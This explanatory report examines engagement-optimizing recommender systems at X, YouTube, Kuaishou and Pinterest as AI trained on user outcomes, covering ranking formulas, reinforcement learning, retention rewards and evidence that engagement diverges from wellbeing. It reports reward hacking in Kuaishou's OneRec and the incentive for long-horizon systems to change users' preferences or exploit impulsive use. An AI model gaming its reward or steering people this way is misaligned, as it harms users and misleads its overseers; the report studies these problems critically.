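# Engagement-optimizing recommender systems as AI trained on outcomes in the world

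## Recommender systems as AI trained on what people do

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as videos, posts, songs or products, for each user. Recommender systems produce TikTok's feed, the suggestions beside a YouTube video and the rows of films on Netflix. Amazon launched the first well-known large system in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000. Social media companies mostly waited until the 2010s, according to Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Recommender systems on platforms like YouTube now serve billions of people, according to *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* by YouTube engineers Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026).

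The early systems recommended items that other buyers of the same product had also bought. Their successors are mostly neural networks, but they still learn from records of what users do. The usual word for these records is engagement, meaning recorded behaviour (clicks, likes, watch time) that a company uses to measure success. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, watching 20-second videos and skipping half of them, generates more than half a million of these records.

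Companies train recommender systems on people's behaviour and also use that behaviour to score them. A chess program can improve without affecting anyone, but a recommender system improves its score only when people do something, such as click, stay or come back the next day. This makes recommender systems one of the most widely deployed examples of AI that companies train and select based on its results in the world. It also raises a question, partly technical and partly about human beings, about how a system affects people when their behaviour determines its score.

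### One request, from start to finish

On 20 January 2026 the social network X published the code behind its "For You" feed, as the trade publication PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X released a later version in May with a guide that lets readers follow a single request through the system (X, 2026).

When a user opens the app, the system loads her recent history (what she liked, replied to and shared) and the list of accounts she follows. It then gathers recent posts by those accounts and posts from a much larger pool by everyone else. To search the larger pool, the system uses one neural network to turn her history into a list of numbers and another to do the same for every post, then picks the posts whose numbers best match hers. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts she has already seen, and posts that come from authors she has blocked or contain words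 she has muted.

Now comes the prediction. For each remaining post, a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) estimates the probability of fifteen different reactions from this particular user. She might like the post, reply, repost it, click on it or linger over it; she might also mute the author or report the post. The system combines the estimates into one number:

score = Σ (weight of the reaction × probability of the reaction)

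Likes and reposts carry positive weights, while blocks and reports carry negative ones. With invented weights of 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −100 for a report, a post with a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report scores 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1. A second post with a 5% chance of a like, a 3% chance of a reply and the same chance of a report scores 0.05 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.25, so it goes higher in the feed although it would get fewer likes.

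The system then lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, adjusts the scores of posts from strangers, sorts the posts by score and keeps the top few. A last check removes deleted posts, spam and violent material, and the feed appears on her screen. X says it has eliminated every hand-engineered feature from the system. So apart from the filters and adjustments, relevance depends entirely on what the network has learned from past reactions.

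Other large platforms work similarly. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on training such systems, describes the typical pipeline as candidate generation, ranking and re-ranking, with the first stage cutting billions of items down to a small subset. Some companies have begun to merge these stages, though the cycle stays the same. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) describes a single model at Yandex Music, a Russian streaming service, that replaced more than 15 candidate generators and the rankers behind them.

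After the feed appears, the user scrolls past some posts, stops at others and eventually leaves. The platform logs all of this and adds it to the training data, and the model is retrained by engineers or on an automatic schedule. Wang and colleagues report that a training run takes a matter of hours for the model that ranks videos on YouTube's watch page. The next version then learns from users' reactions to a feed that an earlier version chose.

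According to Narayanan's figures, users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the recommended posts they see, and TikTok users with a little over 5%. He argues that recommender systems are poor at guessing what one person will do next, and that their power comes from finding material that will hold a large audience or a particular niche.

### Tasks judged by the output, tasks judged by the world

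A task is output-specified if a judge can tell whether the system succeeded by inspecting what it produced. Writing a mathematical proof is a clear example, because a checker can go through the proof line by line, and the verdict does not depend on who reads the proof or what they do afterwards.

An outcome-specified task is one whose success depends on what happens in the world after the system acts. For example, a company might judge a feed by whether people return the next day. The company can't tell from the ranked list alone whether the feed succeeded, so it has to show people the list and wait to see who returns. The same list may bring one person back and drive another away.

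Researchers on language models use the word "outcome" differently from this report. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) describes outcome supervision as feedback on a model's final output, and process supervision as feedback on each intermediate step. A model rewarded for correct final answers in mathematics is under outcome supervision, but its task is still output-specified, because whether an answer is correct does not depend on what people do.

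Parts of a recommender system can also look output-specified. In 2006 Netflix released 100 million film ratings and offered a million dollars for the most accurate algorithm. Netflix checked contestants' predictions against a fixed record, and testing them affected no viewer. But predicting old ratings is only part of a recommender's task. Once a company uses the predictions to choose what people watch, and keeps or drops the system according to what viewers then do, the whole task is outcome-specified.

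### Learning from labels and learning from rewards

Engineers have two main ways to use a log of behaviour to improve a feed. One is supervised learning, in which they train a model on labelled examples. Each example is a user and a post, and the label is what the user did, such as clicking or not clicking. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible.

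Reinforcement learning trains an agent without giving it the correct answers. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks its next action, so that it collects more reward in total. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) applies these terms to recommendation. The state is the sequence of items the user has interacted with so far, the action is the next item to recommend, and the reward is a number computed from the user's feedback.

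How much the future counts depends on the discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1. The quantity that training maximizes is the discounted return:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the immediate reward, R₂ is the next one, and so on. Suppose a sensational post would earn a reward of 1, after which the user closes the app. A milder post would earn 0.6, and the user would stay for two more posts worth 0.6 each. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the sensational post ranks higher, by 1 to 0.6. With γ = 0.9, the milder post ranks higher because it is worth 0.6 + 0.54 + 0.486, or about 1.63. For the same posts and the same user, the ranking flips at a γ of roughly 0.46.

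The horizon is how far into the future the rewards counted in training reach. The discount factor shortens it gradually (at γ = 0.9, a reward twenty steps later counts for about 12% as much as an immediate one), and engineers can also cut it off at a fixed point, such as the end of a session. A system is myopic when its training maximizes only the immediate reward. A system that uses a supervised model to predict clicks and always shows the item most likely to be clicked is myopic, even though it has no explicit discount factor.

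*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes recommenders as traditionally myopic, with a growing trend towards using reinforcement learning to optimize long-term engagement. YouTube's watch-page ranker is of the newer type. It estimates the long-term value of each possible ordering of videos, using a reward that engineers build from what users do within a session.

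### Three places where outcomes enter

People's behaviour shapes a recommender system through the training labels, the reward, and the test a company uses to choose which version to launch. Public discussion of "the algorithm" tends to focus on the model and its training and overlook the launch test.

The training labels come directly from logs of what users did. Someone has to decide which actions count as a success, and that choice determines what the model learns to predict. A model trained on clicks will rank the same material differently from one trained on completed videos.

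The reward usually combines several signals. Wang and colleagues report around a hundred signals and combinations available at YouTube, including watch time, survey responses and measures of retention, meaning whether and how soon a user comes back. They acknowledge that any such formula is a proxy for the stated goal, user satisfaction, which shows up only in delayed, noisy and sparse feedback over days or weeks.

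Companies also run A/B tests, which are randomized comparisons of two versions of a system on live users. *TGR* (2026) reports a typical one by Tencent, the Chinese internet company, on its media platform. For two weeks, 6% of traffic went to a version with a new component for finding candidates. The share of recommendations that users clicked rose by 0.60%, the number of people clicking by 1.34% and total reading time by 1.70%. Tencent then rolled the component out to everyone except a small group of users, who stayed on the old version so that the company could keep measuring the difference. *OneTrans-V2* (2026) reports another test, in which a commercial recommender raised sales per user by 9.74% and the number of days on which users were active by 0.25%.

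The YouTube engineers write the whole arrangement as two nested problems. In the inner one, training finds the parameters θ that minimize the error on a proxy objective, given the logs D and a configuration Φ:

θ*(Φ) = argmin over θ of L_proxy(D; θ, Φ)

Φ covers everything the engineers choose, including the network's design and the definition of the reward. In the outer problem they look for the configuration whose trained model does best on the live metrics M, within limits on things like training cost:

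Φ* = argmax over Φ of M(θ*(Φ))

The two problems can have different time horizons. Training may count only what happens in the current session, while the launch decision depends on whether people are still using the product weeks later. So a company can train a myopic model and still select, across many launches, for whatever keeps people coming back. Someone who looked only at the training objective would not see this selection.

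Human engineers used to limit the speed of the outer loop. Wang and colleagues handed much of it to agents built on Gemini, Google's large language model. The agents read the production code, propose changes (including new definitions of the reward), train the candidates and put the best into live tests. Humans review the results at the end. The number of experiments rose from between one and ten a week to around a hundred. In one case the agents tuned four settings of the reward using live results and no offline measure, and in two weeks found an improvement that engineers had failed to find over several months.

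That launch raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.05% and a metric for the part of the site in question by 0.21%. These gains are tiny, but they accumulate over many launches. The paper does not name the metrics. It describes them as measures of long-term user satisfaction in some places and as business metrics in others, and an outsider cannot check how closely the two match.

### The list, the behaviour and the person

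Arguments about recommender systems often conflate the output (a ranked list), the measured outcome (what the user then does) and the effect on the user (any change in their beliefs, preferences or welfare). Companies optimize the measured outcome, while critics mostly care about the effect on the user.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) gives an example of two users who click on the same articles for different reasons. Alice and Bob are students with new accounts on a media platform. Each is shown the same three articles about student politics and clicks on all three. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. At this point the system's records of the two are identical, so it cannot predict that Alice is more likely than Bob to read a recommended article on federal politics.

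The example concerns what a system can infer about a person, but the same gap exists for how the system changes that person. Articles on federal politics might alter what Bob cares about, and his clicks would show this only indirectly, if at all. Carroll and colleagues point out that standard engagement metrics assign no value, positive or negative, to a change in preferences. A system that completely overwrote a user's preferences would still perform well by those metrics if the user stayed engaged. They also observe that a designer who picks one policy over another is choosing how to influence users, intentionally or not. None of this shows that real platforms change people much, or for the worse, but it does mean that good engagement figures are weak evidence either way.

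Regulators and courts have begun to judge the effect directly. In February 2026 the European Commission, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), listed TikTok's "highly personalised recommender system" among the features at fault, alongside infinite scroll and autoplay. It said TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users' physical and mental wellbeing. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, quoted by Stokel-Walker in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026), said the law at issue, the Digital Services Act, makes companies responsible for their services' effects on users. TikTok called the findings categorically false. A second preliminary finding in November concerned the recommender's "rabbit hole effect", Euronews reported in *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

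A Los Angeles jury decided that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. The Associated Press reported in *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) that Meta has appealed, as has YouTube, which lost in the same case.

The critics also have a measurement problem, because logs don't directly show compulsion. The European Commission therefore pointed to behaviour that might indicate it, such as the time minors spend on TikTok at night and how often users open the app. Frequent opening is closely related to active days, an increase in which *OneTrans-V2* counts as a gain. A company can interpret a rise in such a figure as evidence that people like the product, while a regulator can interpret it as evidence that they struggle to stop using it, and both may be right about different users.

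## How clicks, watch time and return visits become a training target

A company may want people to enjoy its feed and keep coming back. To train a model toward that goal, engineers need a number they can compute from the logs for each recommendation, soon enough to be useful. Over the years they have moved from clicks to minutes watched, then to combinations of many reactions, and in some systems to return visits. Return visits are closer to what the company wants than clicks are, but much harder to learn from.

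### From clicks to minutes

The simplest target is the click. Each impression (each time a user sees an item) gets the label 1 if the user clicked and 0 if not, and the system ranks items by the predicted chance of a click. Clicks are plentiful and arrive within seconds. But people click on a video before watching it, so clicks reflect the title and thumbnail more than the video itself.

By the mid-2010s, YouTube had moved to a different target, watch time. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes a system in which one neural network picks candidates and another ranks them. The ranking network estimated how long a user would watch per impression. According to *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (2017), ranking by click rate often promotes clickbait, meaning deceptive videos that users don't finish.

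Suppose a system must choose between two videos. Video A has a 0.10 chance of a click, and people who click watch for 8 minutes. Video B has a 0.30 chance of a click, but those who click watch for only 1 minute. Ranking by clicks puts B first. Expected watch time is the click chance multiplied by the minutes watched, which gives 0.8 minutes for A and 0.3 for B, so ranking by watch time puts A first.

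YouTube's engineers estimated these minutes with a small change to logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no events. Ordinary logistic regression estimates the odds of a click, the ratio of clicks to non-clicks. According to a second summary of the paper, *deep neural networks for youtube recommendations*, the engineers weighted each clicked impression by its watch time and gave each unclicked impression a weight of one. If 100 similar people see video A and ten of them click and watch for 8 minutes each, the weighted odds are 80 to 90, or 0.89, close to the true average of 0.8 minutes per person. If 30 out of 100 click on video B and watch for one minute each, the weighted odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43, against a true average of 0.3. The method overestimates by a factor of 1/(1 − click chance), so it works well when clicks are rare and slightly favours videos with high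 click rates.

### Choosing the weights

Watch time also misses many of a user's reactions to a video. A user may watch a video to the end and then report it, or watch a few seconds and follow the person who made it. So engineers began to predict many reactions and take a weighted sum of the predictions, as X does in the formula described earlier.

The hard part is choosing the weights, because logs don't record how many likes a follow should be worth. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), by engineers at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, reports hundreds of competing goals on that platform. It criticizes hand-tuned weights for being inaccurate and the same for every user.

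Many companies therefore search for weights automatically, by trying different combinations, measuring the results and keeping the best. Like launch tests, this search lets longer-term outcomes influence the system even when every prediction in the sum is of an immediate reaction. Pinterest, the image-sharing site, chooses weights that improve measures related to retention while leaving immediate engagement roughly unchanged (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*).

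### Learning a policy from old logs

A weighted sum still scores one item at a time. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, treated recommendation at YouTube as reinforcement learning. Their policy took a summary of the user's history and gave a probability to each of millions of videos. They trained it with REINFORCE, an algorithm that adjusts a policy's parameters θ in this direction:

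∇J(θ) = Σ Rₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here sₜ is the user's state at step t, aₜ is the recommended video, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to that video. Rₜ is the discounted sum of rewards from that step onwards. ∇ log π is the change in the parameters that would make the same recommendation more likely. Training multiplies this change by Rₜ, so the update is large if the user went on watching for an hour and close to zero if she left at once.

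The formula assumes that the policy being trained also made the recommendations in the data. A chess program can meet this condition by playing millions of games against itself, but YouTube can't, because it gets new data only by showing real videos to real people. Its engineers had to train the policy on logs of recommendations from several systems, many of which were older or outside the engineers' control.

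Without a correction, the new policy tends to inherit the old policies' biases. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a simulation from the YouTube paper with ten items worth 1 to 10 points. The old policy shows the worst item most often (about 18% of the time) and the best item least often (about 2%). An uncorrected learner chooses each item in proportion to its value multiplied by how often the old policy showed it. Using relative frequencies, that product is 10 × 1 for the best item and 1 × 10 for the worst, so the learner chooses them equally often, under 5% of the time each, and favors the items in the middle. With the correction, it finds the best item.

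The correction multiplies each term by an importance weight:

∇J(θ) ≈ Σ [π(aₜ | sₜ) / β(aₜ | sₜ)] Rₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

β is the probability that the old recommenders would have shown the same video. If they showed it 1% of the time and the new policy would show it 5% of the time, each example counts five times. If they showed it 20% of the time, each example counts a quarter. YouTube had no record of these probabilities, so the engineers trained a second output of the network to estimate them from past choices.

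Very large weights make training unstable. According to Rawat, YouTube capped them at about 20, and watch time fell by 0.52% when engineers raised the cap to about 150. Weighting also can't correct for videos that the old systems never showed. YouTube therefore let a partly random policy handle 5% of traffic, and training on the resulting data raised watch time by 0.07%.

Chen and colleagues also simplified the correction in a way that matters for long horizons. An exact correction would multiply the ratio for the present recommendation by a ratio for every later one. Multiplying so many ratios makes the estimates vary wildly, so they kept only the ratio for the present recommendation. But the rewards in Rₜ partly depend on what the old systems recommended afterwards. The further ahead Rₜ reaches, the more the estimate reflects those systems' choices rather than the new policy's.

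In live tests, a further correction for YouTube showing several videos at once raised watch time by a modest 0.85% and lowered the number of videos viewed by 0.16%. The policy was only one of several systems that nominated videos for a separate ranker. Rawat points out that the experiments never tested separately whether taking the future into account caused the gain.

### Why return visits are hard to train on

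Suppose that showing video A lowers the chance that the user comes back tomorrow by 0.02, perhaps because she regrets the eight minutes, while video B leaves that chance unchanged. If a visit is worth 40 minutes of watching, showing A loses an expected 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 minutes tomorrow. That outweighs A's gain today, so B again scores higher.

| Objective | Video A | Video B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
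| Chance of a click | 0.10 | 0.30 | B |
| Expected minutes today | 0.8 | 0.3 | A |
| Expected minutes today, plus the change in tomorrow's minutes | 0 | 0.3 | B |

The ranking reverses if A lowers the chance of a return by more than 1.25 percentage points, so engineers would need to know the effect of a single video to within about one percentage point. If half of all users normally return the next day, a conventional randomized test would need about 25,000 people in each group to reliably detect a difference that small. Engineers could run such a test for one video but not for billions of them, let alone for each kind of user.

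A company can't tell from ordinary logs which recommendations brought a user back. A user may react to a hundred videos in an evening, but the company sees only one return, hours or days later, and has to decide how much credit each video deserves. Many returns also have little to do with the recommendations. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) notes that social events affect retention at Kuaishou, that retention differs between weekdays and weekends, and that very active users come back soon in any case.

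### Kuaishou trains on the time between visits

Cai and colleagues nevertheless built a system, called RLUR, that trains on return visits. Its reward is the gap between a user's last request in one session and her first request in the next. The policy minimizes the discounted sum of these gaps:

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

T₁ is the gap after the present session. The discount factor γ is 0.95 and applies only between sessions, so a long session doesn't reduce the weight of the return that follows it. A gap about fourteen sessions ahead, or about two weeks for someone who opens the app once a day, counts half as much as the first.

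Existing models predict eight reactions to each candidate video, including likes, comments and long views. Each time the app requests more videos, the policy chooses eight weights for that user, and the system shows the six videos with the highest weighted sums of these predictions. Choosing eight numbers is a much smaller learning problem than choosing among millions of videos.

To assign credit, the engineers trained a second network, called a critic, which uses the user's state and the chosen weights to estimate the total of future gaps between sessions. At the end of a session, training moves the critic's estimate towards the observed gap plus 0.95 times its estimate for the next session. Within a session, training moves each estimate towards the one for the following request. The effect of a late return therefore spreads back to the estimates for earlier choices.

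The engineers deal with the noise in several ways. They divide the actual gap by a predicted one, so a return counts as early or late relative to the prediction. They train separate policies for more and less active users, and give less weight to examples the current policy would be unlikely to produce. They also add a second reward that combines watch time, interactions and a bonus for unfamiliar user histories. The two rewards have equal weights in the final system, so even RLUR trains partly on immediate engagement.

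A simulation built from Kuaishou data gave some evidence that the longer horizon helps. Simulated users returned after an average of 2.001 days with a basic version that counted only the next gap, 1.961 days with the same version at γ = 0.9, and 1.892 days with the full system.

In a live test, RLUR raised how often people opened the app by 0.45%, daily users by 0.2% and next-day retention by 0.053%, compared with fixed weights chosen by an automated search. These effects grew slowly for 80 days and then sharply until about day 100, so a test of a week or two would have missed most of them.

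### Pinterest looks for early signs of a return

Pinterest writes down a similar goal but trains on something else. For a user u and a policy with parameters θ, Wang and colleagues at Pinterest define the ideal retention objective as:

J(θ) = E[Σ γᵗ Rₜ]

Rₜ is 1 if the user returns and is active within a set period after the recommendation at step t, and 0 otherwise. E is the average over the ways the user's visits could go. The engineers consider this objective too hard to optimize directly, so they looked for behaviour within a session that predicts a later return.

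The engineers started with people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them became regular users, defined as being active on at least three days in each of the following two weeks. The engineers tested whether behaviour on the day in between could identify that 4%. From 174 basic measures they built about a thousand candidate measures, and they trained a model on hundreds of thousands of examples. Given one person who became a regular user and one who didn't, the model scored the first higher 65–70% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, so behaviour on that day did predict regular use, but only weakly.

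The most useful step was adjusting for how much people saw. In the raw figures, users who clicked on many Pins (Pinterest's image posts) were more likely to return later, but the same was true of almost everything else that active people do. The engineers then divided each count by the number of Pins a user saw and compared the result with that user's recent habits. After this adjustment, clicks and light browsing across many topics predicted a lower chance of return, while saving Pins and exploring a topic in depth still predicted a higher one.

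In a separate analysis of user sessions, Pinterest expected a user who had saved a Pin and opened it in close-up on the home feed to have 7.80 more feed views before leaving, compared with 4.45 for a user who was simply on the home feed. People whose sessions lasted more than five minutes returned about 2.2 hours sooner, at the median, than those with shorter sessions.

The engineers describe this evidence as "observational rather than causal". Someone planning a new kitchen will save more pictures, browse longer and come back sooner whatever Pinterest recommends, so getting another user to save one more picture may not make her return.

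The main new reward adds up the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow a recommendation in the same session, giving less weight to later ones. A model learns to predict this total, and the system adds this prediction to the others in the weighted sum. Even without reinforcement learning, a supervised model can account for what happens after a recommendation if engineers include it in the labels.

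Other rewards penalize Pins that people open and leave almost immediately, and favour Pins outside a user's established interests. Pinterest's engineers call a chain of related Pins a "rabbit hole" and reward recommendations that lead users productively into one. Pinterest counts saves along the way as a sign of value, though a return visit doesn't prove that the previous visit benefited the user. The European Commission also used the phrase "rabbit hole" for what it considers a fault in TikTok's feed.

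Unlike the logs, live tests provide causal evidence. Pinterest tried the rewards on 1.5% of its traffic for three to four weeks. Rewarding later downloads and screenshots increased the number of sessions with at least one meaningful action by 0.36% and weekly users by 0.1%.

The first penalty for abandoned Pins applied to any Pin that a user closed within one second, and the home feed's overall figures improved. But longer measurement showed that engagement and retention were getting worse among less active users, and the change had drawn activity away from other parts of Pinterest. The engineers found that a half-second limit suited less active users better, and a second version of the penalty improved both engagement and retention. A signal that predicts return visits across all users can evidently be a poor one to train on for some of them.

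### Generating recommendations and scoring them with a model

Kuaishou has replaced the usual chain of candidate generators and rankers with a new system, OneRec, for part of its traffic. OneRec represents each video by three codes, from general to specific. To recommend a video, it generates the codes one after another, somewhat as a chatbot generates words.

OneRec first learns to predict the videos that appear in Kuaishou's logs. This teaches it to imitate the recommender that produced the logs, so the engineers add reinforcement learning to improve on that recommender. OneRec generates 512 videos for each user in a 1% sample. A separate network, the reward model, scores each video, and training makes OneRec more likely to generate the videos with above-average scores and less likely to generate the others.

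OneRec's reward is a score from a network that predicts likes, long views and other reactions and combines them differently for each user, instead of using a single set of hand-tuned weights. Because the score is a prediction, OneRec can be trained without anyone watching the videos it recommends. This makes training fast, but it also makes reward hacking possible, where a system finds outputs that score well without achieving what the designers intended.

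*OneRec Technical Report* describes several problems with the reward. When the reward was the predicted chance of viewing, reinforcement learning increased OneRec's watch-time advantage over the old system from 1.62% to 3.17% in one setting, but the number of videos viewed fell from 4.18% below the old system's to 9.87% below. In another experiment, a change to the training method raised the predicted reward by 5.6% but hardly affected the time people spent in the app. The engineers attributed this to a poorly defined reward and "slight reward hacking". Using the personalized score as the reward increased both watch time and the number of videos viewed. But OneRec also showed more videos from content farms, which recycle other people's clips, until the engineers reduced the reward for those videos.

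Kuaishou tested OneRec on 5% of traffic for one week. Time in the app rose by 0.54% on the main Kuaishou app and by 1.24% on a lighter version, and seven-day lifetime, the company's measure of short-run retention, rose by 0.05% and 0.08%. These gains came from a version that generated many videos and used the reward model to select among them. Without the selection step, time in the app rose by only 0.01% and 0.06%, and likes, follows and comments fell.

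*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) treats reward hacking as a central weakness of the first version. The new system's reward is based on how real users responded to videos they saw. Raw playing time would favour long videos, so the engineers compare it with how long the same user watched other videos of similar length. The top quarter of examples receive a reward of 1, videos that users marked as disliked receive −1, and the rest receive 0.

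Real feedback removes the errors of the reward model, but the report seems to go too far in presenting it as a way to avoid reward hacking. Playing time is itself a stand-in for satisfaction, and a system can increase it in ways that users wouldn't endorse. The choice between the reward model and real feedback made a large difference in the engineers' own comparison. On the main app, the reward model increased comments by 15.5% and real feedback by 0.9%, while real feedback added slightly more time in the app.

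OneRec-V2 raised time spent in the app by 0.47% on the main app and 0.74% on the lighter one, compared with the first version. In a further test, the new system handled all requests from one group of users. Likes, follows and comments rose sharply, but the reward included no incentive to help new videos find an audience, and views of newly uploaded videos fell by 45% on the main app and 37% on the lighter one.

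### How far ahead training reaches

Companies often describe these systems as optimizing long-term satisfaction. The rewards they train on usually cover a much shorter period.

| System | Source | What the reward counts | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's watch-time ranker | Covington and Adams | Minutes watched | One video |
| YouTube's REINFORCE recommender | Chen and colleagues | Signals such as clicks and watch time | 4 to 10 hours |
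| Kuaishou's RLUR | Cai and colleagues | Time between visits, plus immediate reactions | Many visits, with half weight after about 14 |
| OneRec | *OneRec Technical Report* | Predicted reactions | One video |
| OneRec-V2 | *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* | Playing time and dislikes | One video |
| Pinterest's main new reward | Wang and colleagues | Later saves, downloads and screenshots | The rest of the session |

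The figure of 4 to 10 hours comes from Rawat. Newer systems don't necessarily optimize over longer periods than older ones. OneRec uses reinforcement learning, but its reward concerns one video at a time. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) argues that such systems learn to agree with the reward model and do not optimize long-term reward. The OneRec-V2 engineers largely concede this, writing that they rely on rules linking short-term to long-term returns and hope to optimize long-term value directly in future.

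Matveev and colleagues propose a policy that counts rewards over a whole music listening session and keeps several of the importance ratios that YouTube dropped. It beat standard methods in estimates based on logged data, but they did not test it on live users. It also leaves out rewards after the session ends, so it wouldn't capture the effect on tomorrow's visit that decided between videos A and B.

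RLUR shows that a company can train a system across many visits on a very large platform, though the system controlled only eight weights. A longer horizon increases a system's incentive to influence what users do later, including by changing the users themselves. For most of the other systems, companies use return visits mainly to decide what to launch. OneRec's test lasted a week and Pinterest's about a month, so an effect as slow to appear as RLUR's would have influenced neither the training nor the launch decision.

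## What engagement fails to measure

A longer test would catch slower effects, but it would still measure only what people do. Companies generally assume that people who use a feed more also value it more. This assumption relies on what economists call revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they want. It can fail even if a feed never changes anyone's preferences, because people often do things they would rather not do.

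### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest has eaten nearly all of them. The host can't tell from the nearly empty bowl whether the guest loves chips or was hoping the host would take the bowl away.

Their model splits each user into two decision-makers. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. The reflective self cares about whether the time was well spent, and in the model this self's preferences are the user's real ones. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user automatically continues to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay.

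Four numbers describe the situation. The average item is worth v to the reflective self, and spending the same time elsewhere is worth W. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. An item hooks the impulsive self with probability p, which the paper calls "moreishness".

A session then has two phases. In the first, the reflective self wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item is worth v − W. In the second, the reflective self has had enough but the impulsive self keeps going. This phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs the user W. Adding the phases together gives:

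expected value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and stays away if the expected value is negative. With invented values of v = 2 and W = 1, the model gives these results:

| Feed | q | p | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
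| Holds the user's interest longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| Even more moreish | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Too moreish | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Two of these feeds nearly double the length of a session. One doubles the value to the user and the other removes almost all of it, but both would win an A/B test that measured session length. If the company keeps making the feed more moreish, engagement rises steadily until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest this is why some of the heaviest users announce they are deleting their accounts.

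Moreish content can also be better content. Suppose each item's value rises with its moreishness p, from 2 when p is 0 towards 3 as p approaches 1. The user is then best off when p is about 0.68 and sessions last about 12 items. A company that maximizes session length will raise p to about 0.95, where sessions last nearly 30 items and the user gets nothing out of them. Longer sessions are therefore a sign of a better-off user only until p reaches about 0.68, and the session data don't show where that point is.

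The company in this model has no profit motive. It wants to make users happy and goes wrong only because it measures their happiness by their behaviour. Changing a platform's business model would therefore not be enough to solve the problem.

Some companies prefer to target return visits, but this solves only part of the problem. The reflective self decides whether to come back, so a return is better evidence of value than another minute of scrolling. But in the model, users return to any feed worth more than nothing, so a feed worth 1 and a feed worth 20 would have the same retention.

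This result is theoretical and doesn't show how moreish any real feed is. The model also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the ones that count, though some people are happy, on reflection, to have spent an evening on silly videos.

### Teaching the system by saying no

A user who knows her weaknesses might try to train the recommender by skipping items that tempt her. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, worked out how patient she would have to be. In the model, her reflective self decides whether to start an item, and her impulsive self decides how long to stay with it.

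One of Shirali's examples is a listener who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a distracting singer. The system recommends whatever is predicted to produce the most listening, and it updates its estimate of her preferences after each choice she makes. Suppose she listens to the singer for 10 minutes at a time and to calm music for 4. For the system to recommend calm music instead, she has to accept the singer less than 40% of the time. Each time she refuses, she misses a song she would have got something out of.

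If enough other listeners really do want the singer, refusing pays off only when:

horizon > r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer))

Here r is the value of each kind of music to her reflective self, and the horizon is roughly how many recommendations ahead she plans. If calm music is worth 10 and the singer 9, she has to plan more than ten recommendations ahead. If she plans less far ahead, her best strategy is to accept the singer every time, which is the behaviour the system was optimizing for.

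A button that signals disinterest makes this easier, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance, because she can tell the system what she wants without giving up so many songs. If the nuisance amounts to 0.6 in the same units, the required horizon in this example falls from ten recommendations to seven.

The formula gives the longest horizons when the two options are almost equally good, which is also when a wrong recommendation does the least harm. So a long horizon alone doesn't mean users lose much. But Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the system knows their strategies. Real users have to guess at both, which probably makes steering harder than the formula implies.

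### Paying people to stay away

People may use social media more than they want to. Kleinberg and colleagues note that people don't appear less happy when researchers induce them to stop using it, and some appear happier. The best-known of these experiments are by the economist Hunt Allcott and his colleagues.

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much they would want to be paid to give up the site for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. About 61% asked for less than $102. The researchers paid a random subset of this group to deactivate their accounts.

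Many people demanded substantial sums to deactivate Facebook, but those who deactivated it reported slightly higher well-being on average, by 0.09 standard deviations. Deactivation also freed about an hour a day for the average person and left people knowing less about the news. Some weeks after the experiment, when they were free to use Facebook again, they were still using its mobile app about 22% less than the control group.

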